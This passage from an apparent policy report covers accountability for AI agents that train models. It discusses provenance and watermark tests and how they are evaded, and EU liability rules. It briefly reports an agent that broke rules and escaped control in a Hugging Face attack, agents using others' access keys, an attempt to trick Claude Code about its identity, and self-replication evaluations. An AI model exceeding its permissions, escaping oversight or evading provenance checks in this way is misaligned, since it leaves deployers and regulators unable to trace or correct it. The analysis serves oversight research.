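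Two reports from 2025 had called for stronger controls on internal models. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, warned that a misaligned model could do great damage if a company used it for AI research. It proposed that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use, set policies on who may use each internal system and for what purpose, and share some of this information with governments. Such a usage policy could specify which models may train others, which would fix the weakness in OpenAI's research stage.

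In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney called it "successor sabotage" when an internal model corrupts the development of later ones. They recommended learning from the strict security of nuclear and biological laboratories. They also wanted the US government to evaluate more internal systems, so that the companies would not be the only ones to see them. OpenAI's isolated training environments partly follow the first recommendation, but METR's access does not achieve the second because it depends on the companies' consent.

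### Why companies want discretion

The companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic allows itself to redact trade secrets and details of its training methods from its risk reports, which competitors would certainly read. But an account of how an agent trained a successor is largely an account of training methods, so companies are most likely to redact the passages that matter most here.

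Anthropic tries to make up for this with outside review, but it guarantees a full review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it. As long as Anthropic says its models are below the threshold, it doesn't have to arrange a review unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, so people who doubt its judgement about the threshold can't count on a review to test it.

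The speed of AI development is another reason to give companies discretion. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid, because nobody could predict which tests and protections future models would need. The argument about rigidity is convincing, given how quickly agents have improved. The argument about pausing is a weaker reason for secrecy, because a company can tell outsiders what it is doing without slowing down.

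Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A company that can rewrite its rules can weaken them when they become inconvenient, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it follows the rules it has. The companies partly agree with their critics. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ideally decide which developers need to make safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety rules and supports a California bill on standards for AI auditors.

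A regulator might have trouble enforcing Anthropic's plan to log everything or OpenAI's promise of a review before internal use. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but the companies have written separate documents for this purpose. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California and EU law, covers models that it has deployed externally and only "in some cases" those it uses internally. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy.

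### Could anyone name the person responsible?

A company's legal documents may identify which company within a corporate group is responsible for compliance. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU and OpenAI OpCo, LLC responsible in California. A regulator investigating the tax model that an agent trained overnight without permission would then know which company to contact, but not who could have prevented the training.

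Good logs would help more, because they would connect the training job to the agent, and the agent to the engineer who started it. But the engineer had only asked the agent why the model did badly on tax questions. At Anthropic, the regulator could name no one else except the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve reports covering months of work and would probably never have heard of the job. None of the three frameworks names a person who is responsible for each training run.

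A company could fix this by setting its cluster to reject any training job submitted without the name of an employee who has accepted responsibility for it. But if employees had to approve thousands of small jobs, they would soon do so without checking them. A more practical rule would have an employee accept responsibility for everything an agent trains within a fixed compute budget and approve larger jobs individually. The engineer would then have been responsible for the tax model, or the cluster would have rejected the job.

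Such a rule would also help settle when a company knew a model would cross a legal threshold, because an employee who had to approve a larger budget could not easily claim ignorance.

For now, employees are the main check on whether a company's internal records are complete. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of its employees and lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company make an incident public, and if colleagues disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. An investigation might begin long after the training, when the engineer has left and the agent's model is no longer in use, but Anthropic's policy sets no minimum period for keeping the logs.

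## How can anyone tell which model a new model came from?

If a company has deleted its logs, an investigator may still have the finished model and whatever its maker published about it. Fine-tuning leaves good evidence, because it starts from the old model's weights and changes most of them only slightly. Distillation, which trains a new model on an old model's outputs, is harder to trace because the two models need not share any weights. The evidence then has to come from how the new model behaves.

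### What makers declare

Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, held about 2.9 million in July 2026. Each model's page can include a model card, which describes the model and its uses, and a base-model field, which names its parent. The field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding by Eliahu Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of the library's models document no parent. Some of these have no parent to document because their makers started from random weights.

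*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the declared links to map family trees across 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations, and some families went nearly 40 generations deep. About 67% of all models had a card. Cards tended to get shorter with each generation, with a child's card on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models had cards labelled as automatically generated.

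Licences also change between parent and child models. In 15% of some 320,000 links, the child had a different licence, usually a more permissive one. The licence for Google's Gemma restricts some uses, but models derived from Gemma often carry licences with no such restrictions. An agent that chooses a base model by its stated licence may therefore rely on a permission that the original maker never gave.

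Laufer and colleagues counted only links that makers had logged, so their study cannot show how many of those links are wrong. Some are. In June 2024, outsiders showed that Llama3-V was largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats even the parent's name in a model's configuration file as an unverified candidate, because software often fills it in automatically and it may not match any public model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested how well the text of model cards identifies the parent after the base-model field is removed. Searching the text for model names found the correct parent for 54.3% of 2,055 links.

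The EU requires more of general-purpose models. Its code of practice includes a documentation form on which a signatory lists any general-purpose models it modified to make the new one. The signatory must keep the form for ten years after release and show it to the AI Office on request. The Commission's template for the public summary of training content covers distillation by having the provider list the models that generated its synthetic data. The two documents would identify the parent (the model that was modified) and the teacher (the model that generated the data). But both rely on what the provider reports, and a provider whose agent did the training may have only the agent's account of it.

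Software companies have a similar tool, the bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a program's components. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Every inventory had the fields that the format requires, but information specific to AI, such as limitations and safety risks, was often missing, and a standard format helps only if someone has recorded that information.

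Makers can also sign their weights. They compute a hash, a short code that changes completely if a single weight changes, and sign it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can then confirm that a downloaded file is the one the maker released. A signature does not show where the weights came from, since a company could also sign a stolen model. To document ancestry, the maker would have to sign a record that includes the hashes of the parent models.

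### Evidence in the weights

Anyone who has the weights of both models can test whether they are related without relying on declarations. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models started from separate random weights.

The test uses the fact that each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units whose order does not matter. If someone swaps units 17 and 300, along with their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers. In two models with separate random starts, unit 17 of one has no particular reason to resemble unit 17 of the other. Fine-tuning changes the units slightly but leaves them in place. The test finds the best overall pairing between the two models' units and measures how closely it follows the original order:

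r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and dᵢ is how many places unit i's partner is from position i. The value is near 1 for a model and its fine-tuned child, and near 0 for unrelated models. If the models are unrelated, every order of the partners is equally likely, so the researchers can calculate the exact probability of a match this good arising by chance.

Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had trained on 750 billion tokens beyond its parent, Llama 2, which is 37.5% of Llama 2's training. That would pass the Commission's one-third test for a new provider, so a model can have a new provider and still be easy to trace to its parent.

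This test needs no queries, but it needs both models' full weights, and anyone can defeat it by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first realigns the units by comparing how they respond to the same inputs. The second test doesn't give an exact probability, but it reliably separated related from unrelated models, even after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch. It also works on models of different shapes. For example, Meta started the smaller Llama 3.2 3B from layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which ones.

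Bin Adil and Aamir have turned several such methods into a public tool. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of the full 15 gigabytes and compares the sample with 37 well-known base models in about two minutes. In a test on 13 derived models, it identified the right parent every time, and it reported no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The test was small, and the tool has known gaps. For example, it found no match for a model whose makers had expanded their base from 32 layers to 48.

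The tool can also work out the recipe for a merged model. Merging averages the parents' weights, so a sample of the merged model is the same average of the parents' samples:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + α₃x₃, with α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 1

The tool estimates each parent's share, α, in a merged model. For Monarch-7B, it estimated shares of 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, where the model's maker had published 36%, 34% and 30%. But the tool needs a list of possible parents, and if the true parent is missing, it may spread the shares over more distant ancestors. It also did not certify Monarch-7B as a merge, partly because two of the parents were so alike.

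A dispute from July 2025 shows why such results need a baseline. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. The correlation is hard to interpret without knowing that unrelated models score roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. Their own tool reports only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another's, which is the strongest conclusion this evidence can support.

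None of these methods can detect whether a model learned from another model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count a model as independent if it started from its own random weights, even if it learned everything from another model's outputs. When a model starts from a third company's weights, a weight test leads to that company instead of the one whose model taught it. For example, the test would trace DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to Alibaba, whose weights it started from, although it learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1.

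### Comparing answers through an API

Companies often offer a model only through an API, so outsiders can see its answers but not its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the next word fragment that two models produce after the same random prompts. They choose prompts with no obvious continuation, since almost any model would complete a famous quotation the same way. If the new model's output matches the supposed parent's significantly more often than it matches that of any of a set of unrelated control models, they conclude that the two models are related.

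With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. More carefully chosen prompts gave similar results with only 500. Adding prompts did not always help, because the test also picked up similarities between models that had merely trained on similar data. The choice of control models matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the relationships reported on the more varied of the two benchmarks were real.

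*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead. It looks for questions to which the supposed parent consistently gives the same wrong answer and an unrelated model seldom does. A shared unusual mistake is better evidence of a shared origin than a shared correct answer, because two good models will agree on most correct answers anyway. The test asks 40 questions, each with its four options in four different orders, for 160 queries in all. It detected 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly linking 1% of unrelated ones. Older tests, including that of Nikolić and colleagues, detected at most 19.4% of related pairs on the same benchmark, largely because many of the models received their prompts in different formats. When every model received plain text, the best older test reached 81.6%.

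A false positive rate of 1% is still too high for searching a whole library of models. Suppose an agency compares one model with all 2.9 million on Hugging Face, and 1,000 of them are its descendants. The test would find about 878 of these and wrongly flag about 29,000 others, so only about 3% of the flagged models would be descendants. The test is much more useful when an investigator already suspects a particular model.

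Stemma also needs the supposed parent's internal probabilities for each answer, so the parent's maker has to help unless the weights are public. Neither test accounts for attempts to evade it. A company that knew the questions could change its model's answers to them, and heavy retraining can remove the similarities that both tests rely on.

A maker who expects copying can plant a fingerprint in a model before release, usually by fine-tuning it to give fixed replies to a few secret, meaningless prompts. The maker can later send those prompts to any suspect model's API. Suppose there are ten prompts and an unrelated model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving each reply. The chance that it matches all ten is then 10⁻³⁰, so a false accusation is very unlikely.

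Missed copies are the larger problem. Further training can erase the secret replies, and the company running the API can block the strange prompts that trigger them. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated fingerprints previously thought robust. A model distilled from the fingerprinted one is also unlikely to inherit the fingerprint, because the original gives the secret replies only to the secret prompts, which the person distilling it has no reason to send.

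### What a student picks up from its teacher

Watermarked text is more promising for tracing distillation. In a common design, a secret key marks half of the possible next word fragments as favoured at every step, and the model chooses from that half slightly more often than it otherwise would, but not enough for readers to notice. A student model trained on enough of this text learns the same slight preference, and researchers call such a watermark "radioactive".

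Even a weak preference can be detected with enough text. Without a watermark, about half of a student's word fragments should be favoured ones. If 5,200 out of 10,000 are, the excess is 200 and the standard deviation is √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50. The result is four standard deviations above the expected count, and one at least that high would happen by chance about three times in 100,000. The test needs only a few dozen pages of the student's text.

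*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports detecting that a model was trained on watermarked text, with a probability of error below 10⁻⁵, when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning text carried a watermark. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites error probabilities below 10⁻³⁰, even when the teacher model is closed and the test uses prompts that were not in the training data.

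Watermarks do not have to make the teacher's text less useful. In *TextSeal* (2026), researchers trained small students on a teacher's worked solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, and those trained on watermarked solutions improved about as much as those trained on unwatermarked ones. Their test for the watermark needs the student's prediction at every position in the teacher's text, which is easy to get from open weights but not from an ordinary API. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu and Robey (2026) use a stand-in for the student to choose the words that will leave the most detectable trace. Their method worked even when they did not know the student's architecture, and it damaged text quality less than earlier methods did.

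An agent can train a new model without copying a teacher model's text. It can have the new model attempt a task and use the teacher model only to score the attempt. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the scores alone carried a watermark into the new model, where it appeared in the form of the answers and in how the model solved problems. The watermark survived further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

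Rewording or translating a teacher's text before training can also weaken a watermark. An agent might do this without meaning to hide anything, since rewriting examples in a consistent style is a normal part of preparing data. A model trained on web data may also carry a trace of a model the company never used, because the web contains a lot of AI-written text. A strong trace is therefore good evidence that a model trained on the teacher's text, but weak evidence of how the company got that text.

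Students can also pick up traits that nobody put in the text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a student on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another version, the teacher was misaligned, and the student gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

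The effect depended on a shared base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student built on the same model but not one built on Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers explain this with a short piece of mathematics. Suppose the student's weights are θ and the teacher's are θ + Δ, where Δ is small. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between that movement and Δ is

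Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Whatever the data is about, imitating the teacher never moves the student away from it, and usually moves it closer. If the two models start from different weights, the same J no longer describes both, and the guarantee disappears.

The guarantee covers the direction of the movement, not its size. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect appeared in open models when they trained only a small add-on file, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A student that had learned to like wolves named them 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with none, not far above the original 8.9%. The researchers could not examine how OpenAI fine-tunes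 its models, in which the 2025 study had found the effect reliably.

An odd preference shared by two models is therefore poor evidence that one taught the other. The experiments are more useful for showing that a description of training data is incomplete unless it names the model that wrote the data, because someone who inspected a dataset of plain numbers would find nothing wrong with it.

### The distillation dispute of 2026

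In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models without permission. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed Chinese firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The White House made a similar accusation in an April memo.

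In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. They accuse the six firms of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They say the firms got access through routes including shared premium subscriptions and resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also allege that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

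The allegations are detailed, but outsiders can't yet verify them. The advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models each firm allegedly used and the skills it wanted, but include no account records or tests of the resulting models. Some of the dates are also wrong or badly explained. The advisory says DeepSeek used a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on that list had come out. It could have used some of them to train later versions of R1 and V3, but the list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The distillation may still have happened, but these problems are a good reason to ask for the underlying evidence.

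DeepSeek had given its own account a year earlier, in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1. It said that the base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added synthetic data at that stage. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July 2026. The US agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate, but object to the scale, the disguised access and the breach of the American companies' terms.

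The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The advisory calls it the core of the Chinese firms' development strategy, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 16 billion tokens. That is about a thousandth of a large model's pre-training data, but very large for a fine-tuning dataset. Distillation on this scale could plausibly have taught the models much of their reasoning style and coding skill, but not most of their general knowledge.

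Account records are probably the American companies' best evidence. They can show that somebody bought a large number of answers suited to training, but not what the buyer did with them. Watermarks could help show whether the buyer trained a model on those answers. Anthropic published an explanation of Claude's text watermark in August 2026, and if student models inherit that watermark as they did in the experiments, the company could look for it in a rival's model. A neutral laboratory would need to repeat the test with Anthropic's secret key before the result could persuade anyone else. Publishing the key would be a mistake, because others could use it to remove or forge the watermark.

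The dispute over who copied whom would not change who the provider is, since under the EU's rules a student model trained by an outsider is a new model. But the same evidence would matter if an agent did the distilling. The teacher model's records could then mislead an investigator, because an agent may use somebody else's access key, as some agents did in *PostTrainBench*.

### A record for training run by agents

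A useful lineage record would let somebody check each entry against a source that the agent does not control.

| Entry | What it should contain | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The model and version, its tools and the instructions it received | The agent's maker, from usage logs |
| Deployer | The legal name of whoever set the agent to work, and the accounts it used | The cloud company, from account and payment records |
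| Parent models | A hash of every set of weights that went into the new model | Anyone with both sets of weights |
| Data | A hash and source for each dataset, and every model that wrote or scored examples | The teacher's maker, from API logs or a watermark |
| Compute | Processor hours for training, trial runs and synthetic data, listed separately | The cloud company, from its bills |
| Approver | The person who authorised the run, the date and the budget | An auditor or regulator, from the company's access records |

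The insurer whose agent trains a model to sort claims letters could produce most of this with little extra work. It knows which account it gave the agent, and the cloud company already measures the processor hours. The entry for training data is the hardest, because a hash proves which file the agent used but not which model wrote the text. The agent's software would have to record the source whenever it called a teacher model.

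As with activity logs, the training system, not the agent, should write the record. Erfan and colleagues describe several research tools that do this. AIBoMGen produces a signed record during training, with hashes of the data and details of the computing environment. Laminator and AICert tie similar records to secure hardware, which makes them harder to fake. These tools can show that a recorded run took place as described, but they can't rule out that the agent prepared the data elsewhere or carried out another, unrecorded run.

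When somebody uploads a model, a model library could compare the new model's weights with only those of the declared parent. This takes minutes and avoids the many false matches that come from searching millions of models. It would make a false claim about a fine-tuned model's parent fairly easy to catch. A distilled model's origin would still be difficult to check, because the company best able to identify the teacher model is the one that made it, often a competitor with an interest in the answer.

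## Who answers when no company is involved?

When people talk about agents training models "in the wild", they may mean a hobbyist whose agent fine-tunes an open model, a loose group that trains a model over the internet, or a deployer who hides. They may also mean an agent that keeps working after its deployer has lost control of it or stopped paying attention. Only a runaway or forgotten agent comes close to having no owner. In the other cases there are people the law could address, though it excuses some of them and the authorities may never find others. A test of a model's weights may show that it descends from Llama, but not who trained it.

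### A hobbyist with an open model

Suppose a student in Ghent has an agent fine-tune an open model with 8 billion weights to write detective stories, and the agent uploads the result to Hugging Face through her account. An individual can be a provider, and under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, the possible provider here is the student, not Hugging Face.

The student is probably not a provider, though. Her fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model, so she does not meet the Commission's test for modifiers. To train a general-purpose model from scratch, she would have to spend about $110,000 renting processors just to reach 10²³ FLOP, assuming an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed.

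In a project like that, agents save more labour than money. In October 2026, the Silicon Valley start-up Mirendil announced that one researcher had trained a coding model with between 100 and 500 billion weights in three and a half months, for less than $10 million. According to 凤凰网's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), agents wrote more than 99% of the code, while the researcher decided what to try and which results to trust. A rich individual could presumably do the same without founding a company. At the prices above, $10 million buys about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so they could train a general-purpose model but would stay just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

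Even a model of that size has a provider only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". The supply can be free of charge, and the Commission gives uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. But the Commission also says its examples should be read together with its Blue Guide to EU product rules, under which occasional supplies by hobbyists do not normally count as commercial. The factors in the Blue Guide are how regularly someone supplies products, what the products are like and what the supplier intends. The student is probably not a provider if she uploads one model for fun, but her activity is commercial if she releases a new one every month to attract paying customers to a story-writing service.

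A model that nobody supplies commercially may have no provider. In that case, nobody has to give the AI Office any documentation, and the Commission cannot demand a recall, because it can only demand one from a provider.

The student is not a deployer either, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this exclusion broadly, and their examples of personal use include making deepfakes and spreading them on social media. Use becomes professional if the person regularly gains an economic benefit from it. Being a deployer would change little here, since the Act's duties for deployers mainly concern high-risk systems and the labelling of some AI-generated content, not the training of models.

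The original model's maker keeps its duties for that model but takes on none for the student's version. The cloud company that rented out the processor has no duties under the AI Act for that version either, because renting out computing power makes it neither a provider nor a deployer.

Hugging Face also has no duties under the AI Act for a model that it only hosts, but the EU's Digital Services Act does apply to hosts. They must let people report illegal content, though they don't have to search for it, and they can become liable if they know about it and leave it up. These rules would help against a model built to produce images of child abuse. They would do little about an undocumented model with no provider, because the person complaining could not name a duty that anyone had broken.

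### What the open-source exemption removes

Suppose the student does become the provider of a general-purpose model and releases it under a free and open-source licence. She does not have to write technical documentation for the AI Office or prepare information for companies that build on the model. If she lived outside the EU, she would not have to appoint a representative there. She must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, she loses the exemption and has all the duties.

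To qualify, she must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and she may not charge for any of this. Amateurs could easily get these conditions wrong. A "non-commercial use only" clause disqualifies the licence, though many people would think it made a release more innocent. Offering the model only on her own website, with paid advertising, counts as making money from it. If an agent chooses the licence or sets up the website, the student may not know that she has lost the exemption.

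The Commission justifies this on the grounds that open models help research and that publishing the weights already provides a lot of transparency. That is reasonable for someone who wants to build on the model, but less convincing for an investigator, who would need the documentation to learn how the model came about and the representative as a contact in the EU. The Commission itself accepts that an open release may reveal little about the training data, so it keeps the duty to publish a summary of that data.

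### Training a model together over the internet

Processors in an ordinary training run exchange data after every step, which would take far too long over home internet connections. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a way around this. Each participant trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps and then sent the others a summary of how its weights had changed, compressed to less than a hundredth of its full size. The shared model θ then moved by the average of those changes:

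θ_new = θ − α × (1/R) × Σ(θ − θᵣ)

Here R is the number of participants, θᵣ is participant r's copy after its 30 steps, and α sets the size of the move.

Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors could join without permission and leave at any time. A program called a validator tested whether each contribution improved the model and chose which ones to include. Since the validator evaluated participants by their contributions, an AI agent with those processors could presumably have joined too.

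The run still had an obvious coordinator in Covenant AI, which designed the method and employs most of the researchers. The researchers did the final fine-tuning themselves and released the weights under an open licence. As coordinator, Covenant AI would be the natural candidate for provider if the release was commercial. Participants who only lent processors are more like cloud companies, and so are donors. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation gave the computing power for Marin, an openly developed model described in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), but that gift alone does not make the foundation a provider.

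A provider would be harder to find if the organisers published their software and walked away while participants, perhaps including agents, carried on. The collective might then be the provider, but without a membership list or an address it could not answer a request for information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that peer-to-peer training has no "off-switch", because there is no single point of control for a regulator to target. Covenant-72B is a partial exception, because its participants exchanged their updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, a large US company, which could have closed the accounts. The participants could then have moved to another storage company, but the run would have stopped for a while.

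These runs are still small by the standards of AI law. The table estimates training compute with the formula C ≈ 6PD, where P includes only the active weights for Marin.

| Training run | Weights | Tokens | Training compute | Who supplied the processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Approved participants |
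| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Anyone who joined |
| Marin | 23 billion active | 18 trillion (planned) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | A foundation |

Covenant-72B was the largest decentralised training run when its makers described it in March 2026. Its training compute was above the 10²³ FLOP that the EU treats as a sign of a general-purpose model, but only about a twentieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a two-hundredth of the US states' threshold.

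That gap could close quickly. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs has grown about twentyfold a year. If that continues, a decentralised run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP around spring 2027 and 10²⁶ around the end of that year. Epoch AI doubts that such projects will catch up with the frontier this decade, but they could still cross the legal thresholds, which don't rise as the frontier advances.

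Volunteers have gathered that much computing power before. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers and had 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. At the peak speed Epoch AI gives for Folding@home, a network like that would perform 10²⁵ operations in about seven weeks.

A decentralised model that passed the threshold would probably be less capable than its compute suggests. Epoch AI estimates that spreading a training run over 10,000 participants might take six times as much compute for the same performance. On that estimate, a decentralised model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would perform about as well as an ordinary one trained with less than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its provider could fairly argue that it poses no systemic risk.

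### A deployer who hides

Someone who trains and sells a model through false names and intermediaries has the same duties as anyone else, but it is difficult to prove who that person is.

Intermediaries can also change who holds which role. The transparency guidelines say that a company remains the deployer when contractors operate an AI system on its behalf and under its control. But a company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. So if a hidden client orders a model from a freelancer who decides to have an agent build it, the freelancer is the agent's deployer. The client would still be the model's provider if they put it on the market, because they had it developed.

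The host and the cloud company matter most, because they may have the person's email address, payment details and connection records. Authorities in the EU can order a host to hand over what it knows about a user, but a free model library doesn't have to check users' identities in advance. The Digital Services Act requires such checks only from online marketplaces, for traders who sell to consumers there. If the person used a stolen account, the records will identify the account's owner instead. The original model's maker may also have useful records if the agent used the model through an API, but probably none if somebody downloaded the weights.

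The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how hard it can be to identify an agent's deployer from outside. As Booth reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. It disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI revealed its part on 21 July, which a deployer who wanted to stay hidden would not have done.

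### An agent that nobody is watching

A small firm might leave an agent running with access to a cloud account, then lose interest in the project. The agent can keep training models as long as the firm's payment card works. The firm is still the deployer. According to the transparency guidelines, "authority" over a system means responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used, and does not necessarily require technical control.

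It is less clear whether a deployer still has authority over an agent that has escaped, since the deployer no longer decides how anyone uses it. What the agent is doing may help settle this. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejected the idea that OpenAI's agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." An agent that breaks rules to finish its task is still carrying out its deployer's decision. The link to the deployer would be weaker if the agent had finished its task and begun something unrelated.

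If the firm dissolves, there may be no deployer left. The cloud company will probably stop the agent when the bills go unpaid. Any model the agent has already uploaded will stay online, possibly without a provider, because nobody supplied it in the course of business.

The original provider has clearer duties if the escaped model has systemic risk. If the model copied its own weights out of the company, the AI Office expects the provider to report the escape as a serious incident. Losing control of a copy should not end the provider's duty to assess and reduce the model's risks, because the provider would then benefit from its own poor security.

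These duties concern the escaped model, and any model it trains is a separate matter. If the escaped model fine-tunes its own weights, the company that lost it arguably remains the provider, because the agent was the company's tool and no one else has modified the model. If it trains a different model from random weights and uploads it, the company has neither sold nor requested the new model, which may have no provider under the AI Act. The company would then have to report the escape but would not have to document the new model.

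No one appears to have confirmed a case of a training run with no owner, although one could easily go unnoticed. Observers described the Hugging Face attack as the first real-world loss of control over an AI system, but the agent's owner was known within days.

Evaluations suggest that agents have some of the abilities such a run would need. In *RepliBench* (2025), Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether agents could obtain computing power and money and keep themselves running. The agents could rent cloud machines but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up lasting copies of themselves. Those results are more than a year and a half old, and today's agents would surely do better. The tests were also run in controlled settings, so they do not show how long an agent could spend somebody's money without being noticed.

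### Who pays for the harm

Someone injured by a model with no provider may still be able to sue. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly covers software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU recently corrected, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Countries have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and until a country does so, a person there generally cannot sue a private company under it. In August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and five countries, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress.

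Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act by modifying a model should automatically count as a new manufacturer too. This would spare companies from applying two tests. But if courts also adopted the Commission's one-third criterion, someone who removed a model's safety training with a tiny fine-tune might escape both laws. Hacker and Holweg avoid this result because new risks also count under their own test.

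The modifier is not liable if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This could be hard to show for a neural network, since fine-tuning may change every weight slightly.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and the loss of consumers' data. It does not cover discrimination or defamation, and a business like Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The student in Ghent would therefore escape product liability for much the same reason she escapes the AI Act.

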